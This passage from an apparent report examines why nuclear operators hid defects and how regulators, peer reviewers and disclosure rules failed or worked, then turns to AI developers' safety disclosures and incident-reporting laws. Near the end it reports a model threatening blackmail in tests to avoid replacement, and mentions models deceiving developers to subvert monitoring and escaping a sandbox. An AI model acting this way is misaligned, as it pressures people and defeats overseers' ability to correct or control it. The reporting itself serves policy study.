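With s = 1, reporting costs less than hiding once p rises above 0.3. If p stays at 0.1, a regulator could get the same result by raising the penalty above $800 million or by lowering the cost of reporting below about $33 million. Japan's 2003 standard for cracks lowered the cost of reporting.

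Ignoring the risk of an accident, a penalty no larger than the cost of reporting deters an operator only if it expects at least a 50% chance of being caught. The Davis-Besse penalty, for example, reflected the revenue the operator gained by delay.

In practice s is well below 1, because a company cannot lose more than it owns, and the law may limit its losses further. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of liability rules in several industries, notes that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American operators' liability for radiation damage at the most insurance the industry can get.

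If q really is 1 in 10,000 in this example, the added risk costs society only $10 million, while a report costs $100 million. An engineer could conclude that hiding the defect was best for society too, and some of TEPCO's staff reasoned much like this. But they left out the value of a report to other plants with the same part. They also assumed their value of q was right, which nobody outside the company could check.

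### What the model leaves out

People who hide a defect estimate q themselves and usually decide that it is tiny. TEPCO's staff seem to have been right about many of the shroud cracks, but the RBMK's designers, who were equally unconcerned about the control rods, were wrong.

Experience does little to correct such estimates. Suppose a company's staff hide 100 defects over the years. The chance that no accident follows is 99 percent if each defect adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, and still 90 percent if each adds 1 in 1,000. Either way, the staff will probably see no accident and feel that their judgement was right, even though a tenfold error in q is enough to reverse the right answer in the table.

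An organisation can also avoid finding out what q is. Kierans and colleagues cite Juraku and Sugawara, who found that the way Japan governed nuclear power before Fukushima encouraged "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'". TEPCO's handling of its 15.7-metre tsunami estimate fits this fairly well. The company asked for further study and could treat the number as unsettled while the study continued.

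The model also treats the operator as a single person. A maintenance manager who reports a crack is blamed within days for the late restart, whereas a hidden crack may not be exposed for ten years, when somebody else has the job. If a regulator raises p to 0.4, hiding the crack costs the company at least $121 million, so its shareholders should want a report. But the manager still sees little personal risk in hiding it, because they expect to have moved on before anyone finds out. Senior managers can make this worse without meaning to. When Chubu's executives harshly reprimanded the team working on the Hamaoka restart, they made it personally riskier for the team to report bad news.

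An accident might kill staff, a loss that is hard to measure in money. This is the best reason to doubt that their share of the loss is small. But a low q weakens the fear of dying too, because people can easily put aside a remote risk when reporting a defect means certain trouble tomorrow.

Some operators avoided part of the dilemma by repairing defects secretly. When TEPCO clamped the cracked spray pipe at Fukushima Daiichi 1 without telling the ministry, it lowered the risk of an accident while avoiding most of the consequences of reporting the crack. An interest in safety can therefore lead an operator to both repair a defect and hide it.

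Concealment also becomes harder to give up over time. Before the first false report, disclosing the defect costs the operator in the example $100 million. Afterwards, if the regulator applies the full penalty even to those who confess, disclosure costs $300 million, while hiding the defect for another year still costs $31 million or $40 million. With s = 1, confessing is now cheaper than hiding only if p is above about 0.97, compared with 0.3 at the start. This matches the behaviour of Chubu's staff, who confessed only after the NRA asked for the simulation contractor's original reports.

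The same calculation fits TEPCO's admissions in 2007, because the time limit for old falsifications had expired, which lowered F. Every other power company was searching its records too, so TEPCO could expect to share the embarrassment.

### Four kinds of motive

The reasons for not reporting differed from case to case. In the table below, a reputational motive is a wish to protect the standing of a plant, company or reactor type. A commercial motive concerns money, including lost electricity sales. A political motive is a wish to serve a government's aims, and a career motive concerns the positions of the individuals who decided not to report.

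| Case | Main motive | Other motives | Evidence for the motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak explosion, 1957 | Political: weapons secrecy | | Inferred from the secrecy around the whole site |
| Windscale inquiry report, 1957 | Political: the nuclear agreement with the United States | Reputational: public confidence in nuclear power | Macmillan's papers and later interviews |
| Leningrad fuel damage, 1975 | Political: the reactor construction plan | Reputational: the design institute's standing | Inferred |
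| Chernobyl fuel damage, 1982 | Political: Soviet prestige | | The plant's later account |
| Chernobyl explosion, 1986 | Political: fear of panic | Reputational: the future of the RBMK | Politburo records and an interview with a designer |
| TEPCO's inspection records, 1986–2001 | Commercial: short outages | Career: fear of questions about earlier omissions | TEPCO's own account, and the kinds of crack it did report |
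| Shika chain reaction, 1999 | Reputational: embarrassment | | Inferred |
| Davis-Besse letters, 2001 | Commercial: avoiding an early shutdown | | The Justice Department's account |
| TEPCO's ban on the word "meltdown", 2011 | Political: the supposed wishes of the prime minister's office | Reputational: TEPCO's standing | TEPCO's lawyers; politicians disputed it |
| Kori 1 power failure, 2012 | Career: fear of the reaction | Reputational: the standing of an ageing plant | Inferred |
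| Hamaoka earthquake data, exposed in 2026 | Commercial: an early restart | Career: pressure from senior managers | The lawyers' committee |

Political motives appear mostly where a government made the decision, and commercial ones where a company's employees did. The table probably understates career motives, because people rarely write down that they hid something out of fear for their jobs. An official inquiry is more likely to find a missed construction target in the files.

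A government that controls the press and the courts can keep p low and set F at zero, in addition to changing what operators lose by reporting. Workers at Mayak had sworn to keep the plant's secrets, so they faced a penalty for disclosing problems rather than for hiding them. Private companies in democracies did not have this control, so they relied more on outsiders having no reason to ask.

### Why economists expected full disclosure

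In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently argued that this kind of silence should not work. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may keep quiet, but cannot lie, because the buyer will count the apples later.

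Suppose the seller says only that the box holds at least six. The buyer reasons that a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more, so the box must hold exactly six. If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the number, even when it is low.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same conclusion in a more general model and suggested that the model could describe a regulated company trying to persuade its regulator. In the case of cracks, a sceptical regulator assumes the worst about any plant that has not published its inspection results. Operators with sound equipment publish at once to escape suspicion. The plants that remain silent then look worse on average, so operators with slight cracks publish as well. This continues until only the worst plant is silent, and the regulator can infer its condition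 from that silence.

The argument depends on the regulator knowing that the operator has something to disclose. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Real regulators could not verify this. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not harm the business. One explanation is that a manager may have no information, so a manager who has some can pretend to have none. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, finds the same problem in a family of later models. Full disclosure fails when outsiders do not know how much evidence exists and nobody can prove that they have no more.

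Grossman's apples can show how large the effect is. Suppose every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and half of all sellers have not counted their apples. A buyer can no longer treat silence as proof of an empty box. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) adapts an equation from earlier work that gives the count at which sellers start to disclose, which here is about 41. Silent sellers' boxes also hold about 41 apples on average, because the uncounted boxes average 50 and those whose sellers hide a low count average about 21. Buyers therefore pay for a silent seller's box as if it held 41, so a seller who has counted 35 gains by saying nothing.

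The cutoff depends on how many sellers have not counted their apples. Sellers who have counted keep quiet below 24 apples if one seller in ten has not counted, and below 49 if nine in ten have not. In the second case, silence costs them almost nothing because buyers still pay nearly the average price.

The Korean regulator had no reason to be suspicious when Kori did not report its blackout, because on almost every day almost every plant has no accident to report. Before 2003, Japan's ministry could infer slightly more from silence about cracks, since it knew that operators inspected their own equipment, but not much, because they had no duty to report the results. Regulators can infer more from silence when operators must inspect their equipment and file every result, including good ones.

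The problem was even harder at Hamaoka, because there was no natural limit on the number of simulations. Jiang gives the example of a hedge fund that trades in private before showing investors its record. Investors do not know when the trading began, so the manager can leave out a bad early period, and however long the record is, they cannot rule out a longer one. Similarly, the NRA could not rule out that Chubu had simulated more earthquakes than it reported. Even an honest operator could not easily have proved that it had run only 20 simulations.

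Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts, so the seller reports the most favourable ones. This does limited harm in his model, because the buyer knows how many facts there are and assumes that the missing ones are no better than the worst one reported. The NRA could not make that correction, because it did not know that Chubu had left any waves out.

These models explain silence and selective disclosure better than false records. Grossman and Milgrom assumed that sellers would not lie because buyers could check their claims. TEPCO lied when it reported "no abnormality", and the ministry could have checked those reports only by looking inside the reactor or asking General Electric.

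Bertomeu and colleagues show that if very bad outcomes are common enough, silence looks so alarming that companies disclose despite a moderate cost. This contradicts what economists often say, which is that any cost of disclosure leads some companies to keep quiet. The worst outcomes in nuclear power are extremely bad, but the result holds only if silence alarms the regulator, and a nuclear regulator normally took silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

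Evidence from other industries also supports Dye's side. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviewed studies of healthcare, education and finance and found that sellers often don't voluntarily disclose everything, which creates a need for third-party disclosure. It also warns that a certifier with financial ties to the seller has a conflict of interest. Hitachi had this conflict when it changed inspection data for TEPCO, its client.

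### When offenders report themselves

The law can encourage people to report their own offences by reducing the penalty for those who do. Kaplow and Shavell show in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that an offender who cares only about the expected penalty will confess if and only if the penalty for confessing is no more than the penalty for being caught multiplied by the probability of being caught.

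In the earlier example, an operator that hides a defect has a 0.1 probability of being caught and losing $300 million. If we leave out the risk of an accident, the operator will report the defect only if reporting costs $30 million or less. Reporting costs $100 million, so the operator will hide the defect.

Kaplow and Shavell recommend setting the penalty for confessing equal to the penalty an offender would expect, on average, from staying silent. People then have the same reason as before not to offend, and the authority saves money because it doesn't have to investigate those who confess. The reduction for confessing should be largest when the authority would otherwise have little chance of catching the offender. Someone who confesses when the police already hold strong evidence should get only a small reduction, and by this standard Chubu's admission to the NRA in December 2025 deserved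 little credit.

A nuclear regulator can apply this only in part. Kaplow and Shavell treat the cost of confessing as a fine, which the authority can set as low as it likes. For a reactor operator, much of the cost comes from the outage and the repair, which the regulator cannot waive if the defect is dangerous. An operator that pays no fine may still lose $100 million. Leniency can keep a confession from costing even more, but the regulator also needs a real chance of finding what operators hide.

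Kaplow and Shavell offer three explanations for why many offenders still do not come forward. The discount may be too small. Offenders may underestimate the chance or size of the penalty, or not realise that they have broken a rule. And some know that the authority is unlikely to find out in their case. The last explanation fits TEPCO's maintenance staff best, since they controlled the records that inspectors would read.

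Some direct evidence from nuclear plants suggests that closer scrutiny leads to more honest reporting. French law requires departments (similar to counties) to subsidise local commissions that monitor nuclear stations and inform residents. In *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017) compared spending on this monitoring with the incidents that plants reported from 2008 to 2015. Another version of the study, *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, uses records going back to 1978 and concludes that local monitoring significantly improved compliance with self-reporting rules but had little or no direct effect on safety.

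This is roughly what the model predicts if monitoring mainly raises p. So a plant that starts reporting more incidents may have become more candid without becoming more dangerous, and a regulator that punishes operators for the number of incidents they report would discourage the reports it needs.

### Whether the known cases are typical

A defender of the nuclear industry could object that these cases are a biased sample, because an operator that finds a crack, reports it and repairs it rarely makes the news. According to *France Releases Report On ‘Significant Events’ At Civil Nuclear Facilities* (Dalton, 2018), French nuclear facilities other than power stations reported 233 significant events to the regulator in 2015 and 218 in 2016. None had significant consequences, and hardly anyone outside the industry will have heard of them.

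The objection is correct that exposed cases cannot show how often operators hide defects. Suppose an industry finds 1,000 defects and the public eventually learns that operators concealed ten of them. The public would see the same ten cases whether operators had hidden 50 defects and outsiders discovered one in five, or operators had hidden 500 and outsiders discovered one in 50.

The second possibility shows that the bias runs in both directions, because the record omits successful concealments as well as honest reports. Research that starts from disasters has a similar limit. Chernov, Ayoub and colleagues (2023) wrote *Factors That Obstruct the Reporting of Information About Risks* as a follow-up to a study in which two of them examined dozens of major accidents to find out why warnings had not got through. Such a study can identify obstacles, but it reveals little about how often people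 overcame them.

The bias hardly affects the claim that an interest in safety does not guarantee honest reports. A few well-documented counterexamples are enough to support that claim, and the cases come from five countries and several kinds of owner. The bias affects claims about motives more, because outsiders are more likely to discover concealment that leaves physical damage or involves many people. The motives in the table may therefore differ from those in undiscovered cases.

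Some of the Japanese evidence is less selective. In late 2006, NISA ordered a search of every power company's records, whether or not anyone suspected a problem. TEPCO searched its own records and made 199 admissions, which cannot be turned into a rate without knowing how many tests it carried out over those decades. But the admissions do show that the problem exposed in 2002 was not limited to a few unusual employees at a few plants. In 2002, however, NISA found no false entries in three other companies' crack records.

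TEPCO's employees reported the cracked shroud bolts but hid the cracks at the base of the Daiichi 2 shroud, which would have cost much more to report. They had the same regulator and presumably the same wish to avoid an accident in both cases.

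## How the concealment ended and what oversight had missed

Routine inspections by regulators exposed none of the concealments in the table below. Peach Bottom, in the last row, is an American plant whose control room operators slept on duty.

| Case | Time hidden | What exposed it | Who had missed it or kept quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak explosion, 1957 | 19 years until wide publicity, almost 32 until the official admission | An exiled scientist | The CIA kept quiet; the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called the story rubbish |
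| Windscale inquiry report, 1957 | 30 years | The routine release of government papers | The prime minister withheld it |
| Leningrad fuel damage, 1975 | More than 10 years from staff at other plants | Reviews after the Chernobyl explosion | The safety committee belonged to the ministry that hid the accident |
| RBMK rod-tip effect, measured in 1983 | Over 3 years from foreign experts | Western analysts' calculations | The IAEA's advisers accepted the Soviet account in 1986 |
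| Chernobyl explosion, 1986 | About two days | Radiation alarms in Sweden | Soviet ministries and the Politburo kept quiet |
| TEPCO's inspection records | Up to 16 years | A former inspector for a contractor | The ministry relied on TEPCO's records |
| Chain reactions at Fukushima Daiichi 3 (1978) and Shika 1 (1999) | 28 years and almost 8 years | A search of old records that the government ordered | The regulator, including in its 2002 investigation |
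| Davis-Besse letters, 2001 | Several months | Workers who found a hole in the reactor head | The NRC, which had inspectors at the plant |
| Kori 1 power failure, 2012 | Just over a month | A conversation overheard in a restaurant | The regulator |
| Hamaoka earthquake data | About 11 years from the first application | An outside tip | The NRA; Chubu's managers dismissed two warnings |
| Peach Bottom, 1987 | At least five months | Engineers from a contractor | Plant managers, INPO and the NRC |

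The table understates how often inspectors uncover concealment, because cases they end within a week rarely become famous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nation's Nuclear Power Plants Average a Fine a Week in Safety Penalties* (1991), American plants had paid $18.5 million in fines since 1987, and inspectors and employees had exposed many of the violations.

Still, some overseers had good evidence and did little with it. A photograph taken at Davis-Besse in spring 2000 showed rusty streams running down the reactor head. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Inspections* reports that the owner assumed water had leaked onto the head from above and restarted the reactor. Inspectors may also have felt discouraged from looking. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the American campaign group POGO, cites a 1993 report in which NRC inspectors told the agency's inspector general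 that they had been dissuaded from finding violations.

### Why peer reviewers promise secrecy

Peer review is meant to catch what such inspections miss, because the reviewers do the same work as the people they watch. About a third of an INPO team are permanent staff, a third are on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months, and a third come for a single review. Members of the last group cannot work for the company under review. The team also watches crews handle simulated emergencies. INPO posts lessons that are useful to other plants on a private website, without naming the plant reviewed.

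GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, sets out INPO's reasons for keeping its evaluations confidential:

- INPO measures plants against a standard of excellence, so its reports consist mainly of shortcomings and would make even a lawful plant look bad.
- Staff would speak less openly if their comments might become public.
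- A company worried about its reputation would become defensive and aim only to meet the legal minimum.
- Publication would turn INPO into a second regulator.

The second reason matters most for concealment, because a worker may tell a visiting colleague about a bad practice that they would never describe to a government inspector. But the promise also protects the company, and it gives reviewers no way to force the company to act.

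WANO promises the same secrecy to operators who answer to different governments. TEPCO belonged to WANO throughout the 1990s, while its staff were leaving cracks out of inspection records, and WANO's reviewers played no known part in exposing the omissions.

### What INPO knew about Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran two working reactors at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, described INPO's dealings with the company in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board. Austin, a company executive, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

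In December 1984 INPO's team found clear signs that Peach Bottom was getting worse. Managers were unwilling to confront or correct their staff, and some thought head office would overrule them if they tried. A year later INPO gave the plant its lowest grade, a 5, and Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers responded defensively. Pate wrote again, sent a team to check on progress, and in April 1986 met the two top executives privately after staff had mishandled control rods. In October 1986 INPO raised the grade to a 4.

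In June 1986 the NRC also criticised "sloppy work practices and a sense of complacency" at the plant, and that November its chairman met the chief executive in private. So INPO and the NRC both knew that the plant was badly run and had told the people in charge.

In late 1986 the company hired six General Electric engineers to make the control room more professional. They saw operators sleeping and told managers. When nothing improved, they went to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency received the information on 24 March 1987 and ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that operators had been sleeping on night shifts for at least five months.

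The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gives a different account, in which INPO's inspectors had reported problems including sleeping operators, and INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. Pate's letter is the better source because he had an incentive to credit his own organisation, INPO, but credited the engineers instead. His chronology doesn't mention sleeping until the NRC's order. INPO probably didn't know about the sleeping, though it had long known about the conditions that allowed it.

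Even after the shutdown, INPO depended on what the company chose to reveal. Philadelphia Electric refused to let it read the internal investigation, and relented only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. When an INPO manager saw the interviews in December 1987, the conduct described in them was worse than the company had admitted. One person described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. Others described video games, rubber-band fights and times when the room was understaffed.

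Pate blamed head office and thought the company was scapegoating the operators. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) also faulted plant and corporate management for failing to identify and correct the problem. Several top executives lost their jobs, and INPO gained a reputation for being able to bring down a company's leaders.

The NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million and, for the first time, fined individual operators. The individual fines were $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The shutdown was far more expensive, with the company spending about $250 million on plant changes, replacement electricity and its share of the fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

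### Whether peer pressure and insurance made plants safer

American plants did improve. By 2011 they had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns a year than in the 1980s, and the Deepwater Horizon commission reports that the industry had cut its rate of radiation accidents by a factor of six. About 40 percent of plants received INPO's top grade, and 10 to 15 percent received a 3 or a 4. No plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

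The commission credits INPO with part of this improvement, and the mechanism is plausible. INPO's grades put chief executives under pressure from their peers, who could also lend them staff to fix problems. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), added a financial incentive. No operator has ever left INPO, and one that did would have to show NEIL an equivalent form of oversight and would probably risk losing its insurance.

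Trout explains why this arrangement is better than ordinary insurance. Insurance can make a company careless because someone else pays for part of its losses. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer does enough to counter that carelessness, for example by monitoring customers and charging risky ones more. NEIL could do both with INPO's help.

But the figures don't separate INPO's influence from the other changes after Three Mile Island, including stricter regulation, better equipment and more experienced crews. There was also no comparable group of American plants outside INPO. The grades are weak evidence because INPO awarded them.

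Individual plants give reasons for doubt. The commission writes that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after receiving one. NEIL, the insurer, had also required the company to let it see INPO's evaluations from November 1984, so it had the same warnings. Davis-Besse belonged to INPO while acid was eating through its reactor head, and it cannot have received a 5 then, because no plant did. Peer pressure seems to have worked well on problems that reviewers could see and executives could not deny, but less well when the company kept the problem from reviewers or did not know about it.

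### What the public did not learn

The NRC can read INPO's evaluations, but for years it did not always read them. Kenneth Carr, the NRC's chairman, testified that he had read none of INPO's reports on the Seabrook plant before he licensed it for full power, according to a letter to him from the U.S. House of Representatives (1990). Carr had said the agency did not have enough people to read every report on every plant.

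In August 1990 the NRC told its resident inspectors to read each INPO evaluation promptly. GAO found that the inspectors still could not keep copies or use the evaluations as a basis for regulatory action. They could raise a serious safety question with the operator, but NRC staff could not name a case in which an evaluation had led to this. The staff said inspectors usually knew about the problems already.

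INPO also sends operators warnings about faults that could occur at other plants. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue its own public warning because INPO had already sent a private one. In one case, relief valves at three plants were wrongly set, which could have disabled a safety system. The other operators learned of the fault, but the NRC never published a notice. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent.

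The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, had asked for these warnings in 1984. A panel of judges wanted ordinary plant workers to testify on whether secrecy affected their willingness to talk to INPO, which would have tested the main argument for confidentiality. But the full court reheard the case and chose a simpler rule. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), seven of the D.C. Circuit's eleven judges held that the government may withhold commercial information that a company supplies voluntarily and would not normally publish. The reports counted as voluntary even though the NRC could have compelled operators to hand them over.

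The group later obtained INPO evaluations from 1992 and 1993 and compared them with the NRC's public reports. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reported that fewer than half of INPO's criticisms appeared in the public versions. INPO had listed 35 problems with training and qualifications, and the NRC had addressed 13. Nobody independently confirmed that the leaked papers were genuine. The NRC replied, correctly, that INPO looks at matters beyond safety regulation, but poor training could easily matter in an emergency.

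Operators had to report individual events to the NRC, and those reports were public. But outsiders did not see the expert judgement of how well a plant was run. Someone living near Peach Bottom in 1986 had no way to learn that the industry's own reviewers had put the plant in their lowest category.

### How to estimate what inspectors miss

Inspection reports list the violations that inspectors found, so they cannot directly show how many were missed. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, addressed this problem using data from more than a thousand NRC inspections. He modeled the number of violations in each inspection period as random, with an average rate that could differ between plants, and allowed for violations that inspectors overlooked or that lasted from one inspection to the next. He used these models to study how detection rates varied among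 inspectors and whether undetected violations were related to abnormal events.

The number of violations an inspector finds depends on how many the plant has and what share the inspector detects, so we can't work out either from the count alone. An average of six could mean ten violations of which the inspector finds 60 percent, or 20 of which the inspector finds 30 percent. If two inspectors visit similar plants and one finds twice as many violations, the other is probably missing at least half, but we still don't know how many the better inspector misses.

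Violations that persist can help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors find 60 violations and the plant corrects them. An equally thorough second inspection finds 24 more that had been there all along. If there were N violations at the start, then:

- first inspection: Nd = 60
- second inspection: N(1 − d)d = 24

Dividing the second equation by the first gives 1 − d = 0.4. The inspectors therefore detect 60 percent of violations, the plant began with 100, and 16 remain undiscovered.

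The estimated total number of violations depends heavily on the share that inspectors detect. According to GAO, the NRC found 12,170 violations in fiscal years 1981 to 1986. Inspectors would have missed about 1,350 more if they detected 90 percent of all violations, and about 8,100 if they detected 60 percent.

This simple calculation assumes that every violation is equally easy to find, which is not true when an operator conceals some of them. If staff have removed a crack from the records, both inspections may miss it, and the calculation then leaves it out. The calculation therefore probably underestimates how many concealed violations inspectors overlook.

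Later evidence suggests that detection remained uneven. In 2013 GAO recommended that the NRC find out why its regional offices differed in identifying and resolving problems, and the NRC agreed. The Union of Concerned Scientists found that many of the near misses at American plants in 2012 involved faults that had existed for years or decades. The plants' own tests and inspections should have found them.

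### Where people do report their own failures

Some systems nevertheless bring in large numbers of reports that embarrass the people who file them.

American nuclear operators must report events such as reactor shutdowns and departures from a plant's technical limits, many of which harm nobody. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, notes that American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research all clearly define what counts as an incident, and all include near misses. Such definitions remove much of the discretion that TEPCO's staff had when they were asked to report flaws without being told what size to report, because a shift manager who must report every departure from a limit does not have to decide whether each one is serious.

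Aviation also protects individuals who report mistakes. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA is a suitable recipient because it has no power over a pilot's licence, and it removes names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally does not use them to punish people, and it usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

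Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has an audit policy that can lower the fine for a company that finds, discloses and corrects its own violation. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better and improved their environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these companies less, which the results suggest was justified.

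The benefit of self-policing may be limited to companies that were already fairly careful. In a 2008 version of the study, Toffel and Short found fewer accidental releases of toxic pollution among self-policing facilities with clean records, but no such effect among those with a history of violations. A regulator that relaxed inspections for every company that reported its own violations would therefore be too lenient with those that had poor records.

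Companies also confessed more often to small offences, such as faulty paperwork, than to illegal emissions. According to *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), a company that accepts the EPA's offer must still give up whatever it gained by breaking the rule and pay to correct the violation, and the agency may still prosecute.

| System | Duty to report | Protection for those who report | How else the matter might come out |
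|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear event reports | Yes, including many harmless events | Little; the reports are public | Resident inspectors and staff |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | No | Names removed; penalties usually waived | Radar records, controllers and other crews |
| EPA audit policy | No | Lower fines | Inspections and employees |

The systems combine duty and protection differently, but in each of them someone else may well discover what a person doesn't report. Kori's manager had a clear duty to report the plant's power failure but hid it, probably because he expected nobody outside the plant to find out. Studies of the EPA's policy disagree about whether more inspections lead to more disclosures, so the risk of discovery is unlikely to be enough by itself either. A large number of reports also doesn't prove that people report everything. Davis-Besse's engineers misled the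 NRC even though the plant was subject to the American reporting rules.

### What happened to the people who spoke up

Operators at Peach Bottom resented the engineers who worked beside them. They kept one engineer away from the controls, and they threw out a quality inspector and laughed about it afterwards. The engineers' report succeeded because the NRC checked it independently and acted within a week. Kei Sugaoka's letter about TEPCO was just as specific, but the Japanese ministry took it to the company and revealed his name.

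At Chubu, senior managers dismissed warnings from inside the company. Some informants are also implicated in the wrongdoing. Andrew Siemaszko, the supposed whistleblower at Davis-Besse, was convicted over the letters to the NRC. Regulators therefore have to examine an informant's own role as well as the allegation.

The NRC received another tip about Peach Bottom on 27 March 2007, almost exactly 20 years after the first. It heard that contract security guards were routinely sleeping in the room where they waited to respond to intruders, and that managers knew. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, the agency wrote to the plant's owner on 30 April.

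## What AI developers disclose about their own safety failures

No regulator stations inspectors inside AI companies, so outsiders learn about safety problems there mainly from documents that the companies write themselves.

AI developers disclose safety information mainly in system cards and safety frameworks. A system card describes the tests and known risks of one model, and developers usually publish it when they release the model. A safety framework sets out which dangers a company will test for and how it will respond. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has risk tiers for hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It also has a section on reporting serious incidents to outsiders. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and a report on each new frontier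 model.

A company can use a model internally for months without releasing it, and the public may never see a system card for it. California law requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The public does not receive these summaries.

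### What companies published before the summer of 2026

Developers have sometimes published unflattering results. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that the model had attempted blackmail in tests. Acting as an assistant at a fictional company, the model read e-mails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84 percent of runs even when the e-mails said that the replacement shared its values.

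Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure does not show how the model behaves in ordinary use. But no law required the company to publish the figure, which made a new product look dangerous on the day of its release. A bad result from a staged test is still easier to publish than a real failure, because it has harmed nobody and can make the company's testing look thorough.

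Two months earlier, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. In 2023 it had promised the US government that it would publish one for every significant new model. Google called the release experimental and said it had tested the model, but users had no way to check what the tests had found. About three weeks later, it published a short model card, which critics found thin.

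The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The grades are based on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall grade | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D |
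| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | D- |

The information-sharing grades are only a rough guide to how open companies are about their failures. Just one of the ten indicators directly concerns the reporting of serious incidents. Others cover whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. The reviewers also had to rely on what companies had disclosed. They could not have known, for example, that staff at OpenAI had noticed the first signs of a serious problem about a week before evidence collection ended.

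### What American states count as a critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", and all three define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
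- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

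A developer therefore does not have to report a stolen model or a loss of control if nobody gets hurt, unless the event meets every condition in the last item. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a much broader definition that includes events that could have caused harm but did not. Arnold and Llerena point out that a law covering only deaths and enormous losses gives the government little information it would not already have.

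The reports can also be very brief, since the laws require little more than the date and a short summary. In California, a developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to notify the Office of Emergency Services, but it does not have to tell the public (KQED, *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

### Incident reporting in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

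A voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission published a reporting form in November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing the form is not an admission of wrongdoing. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine them for supplying incomplete information.

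The European definition covers more kinds of harm than the American one, but it still requires harm. TNW points out that no clear deadline applies when a model behaves in ways nobody intended without causing measurable damage. The Act's reporting duty also begins only when a developer puts a model on the market.

### The Hugging Face incident

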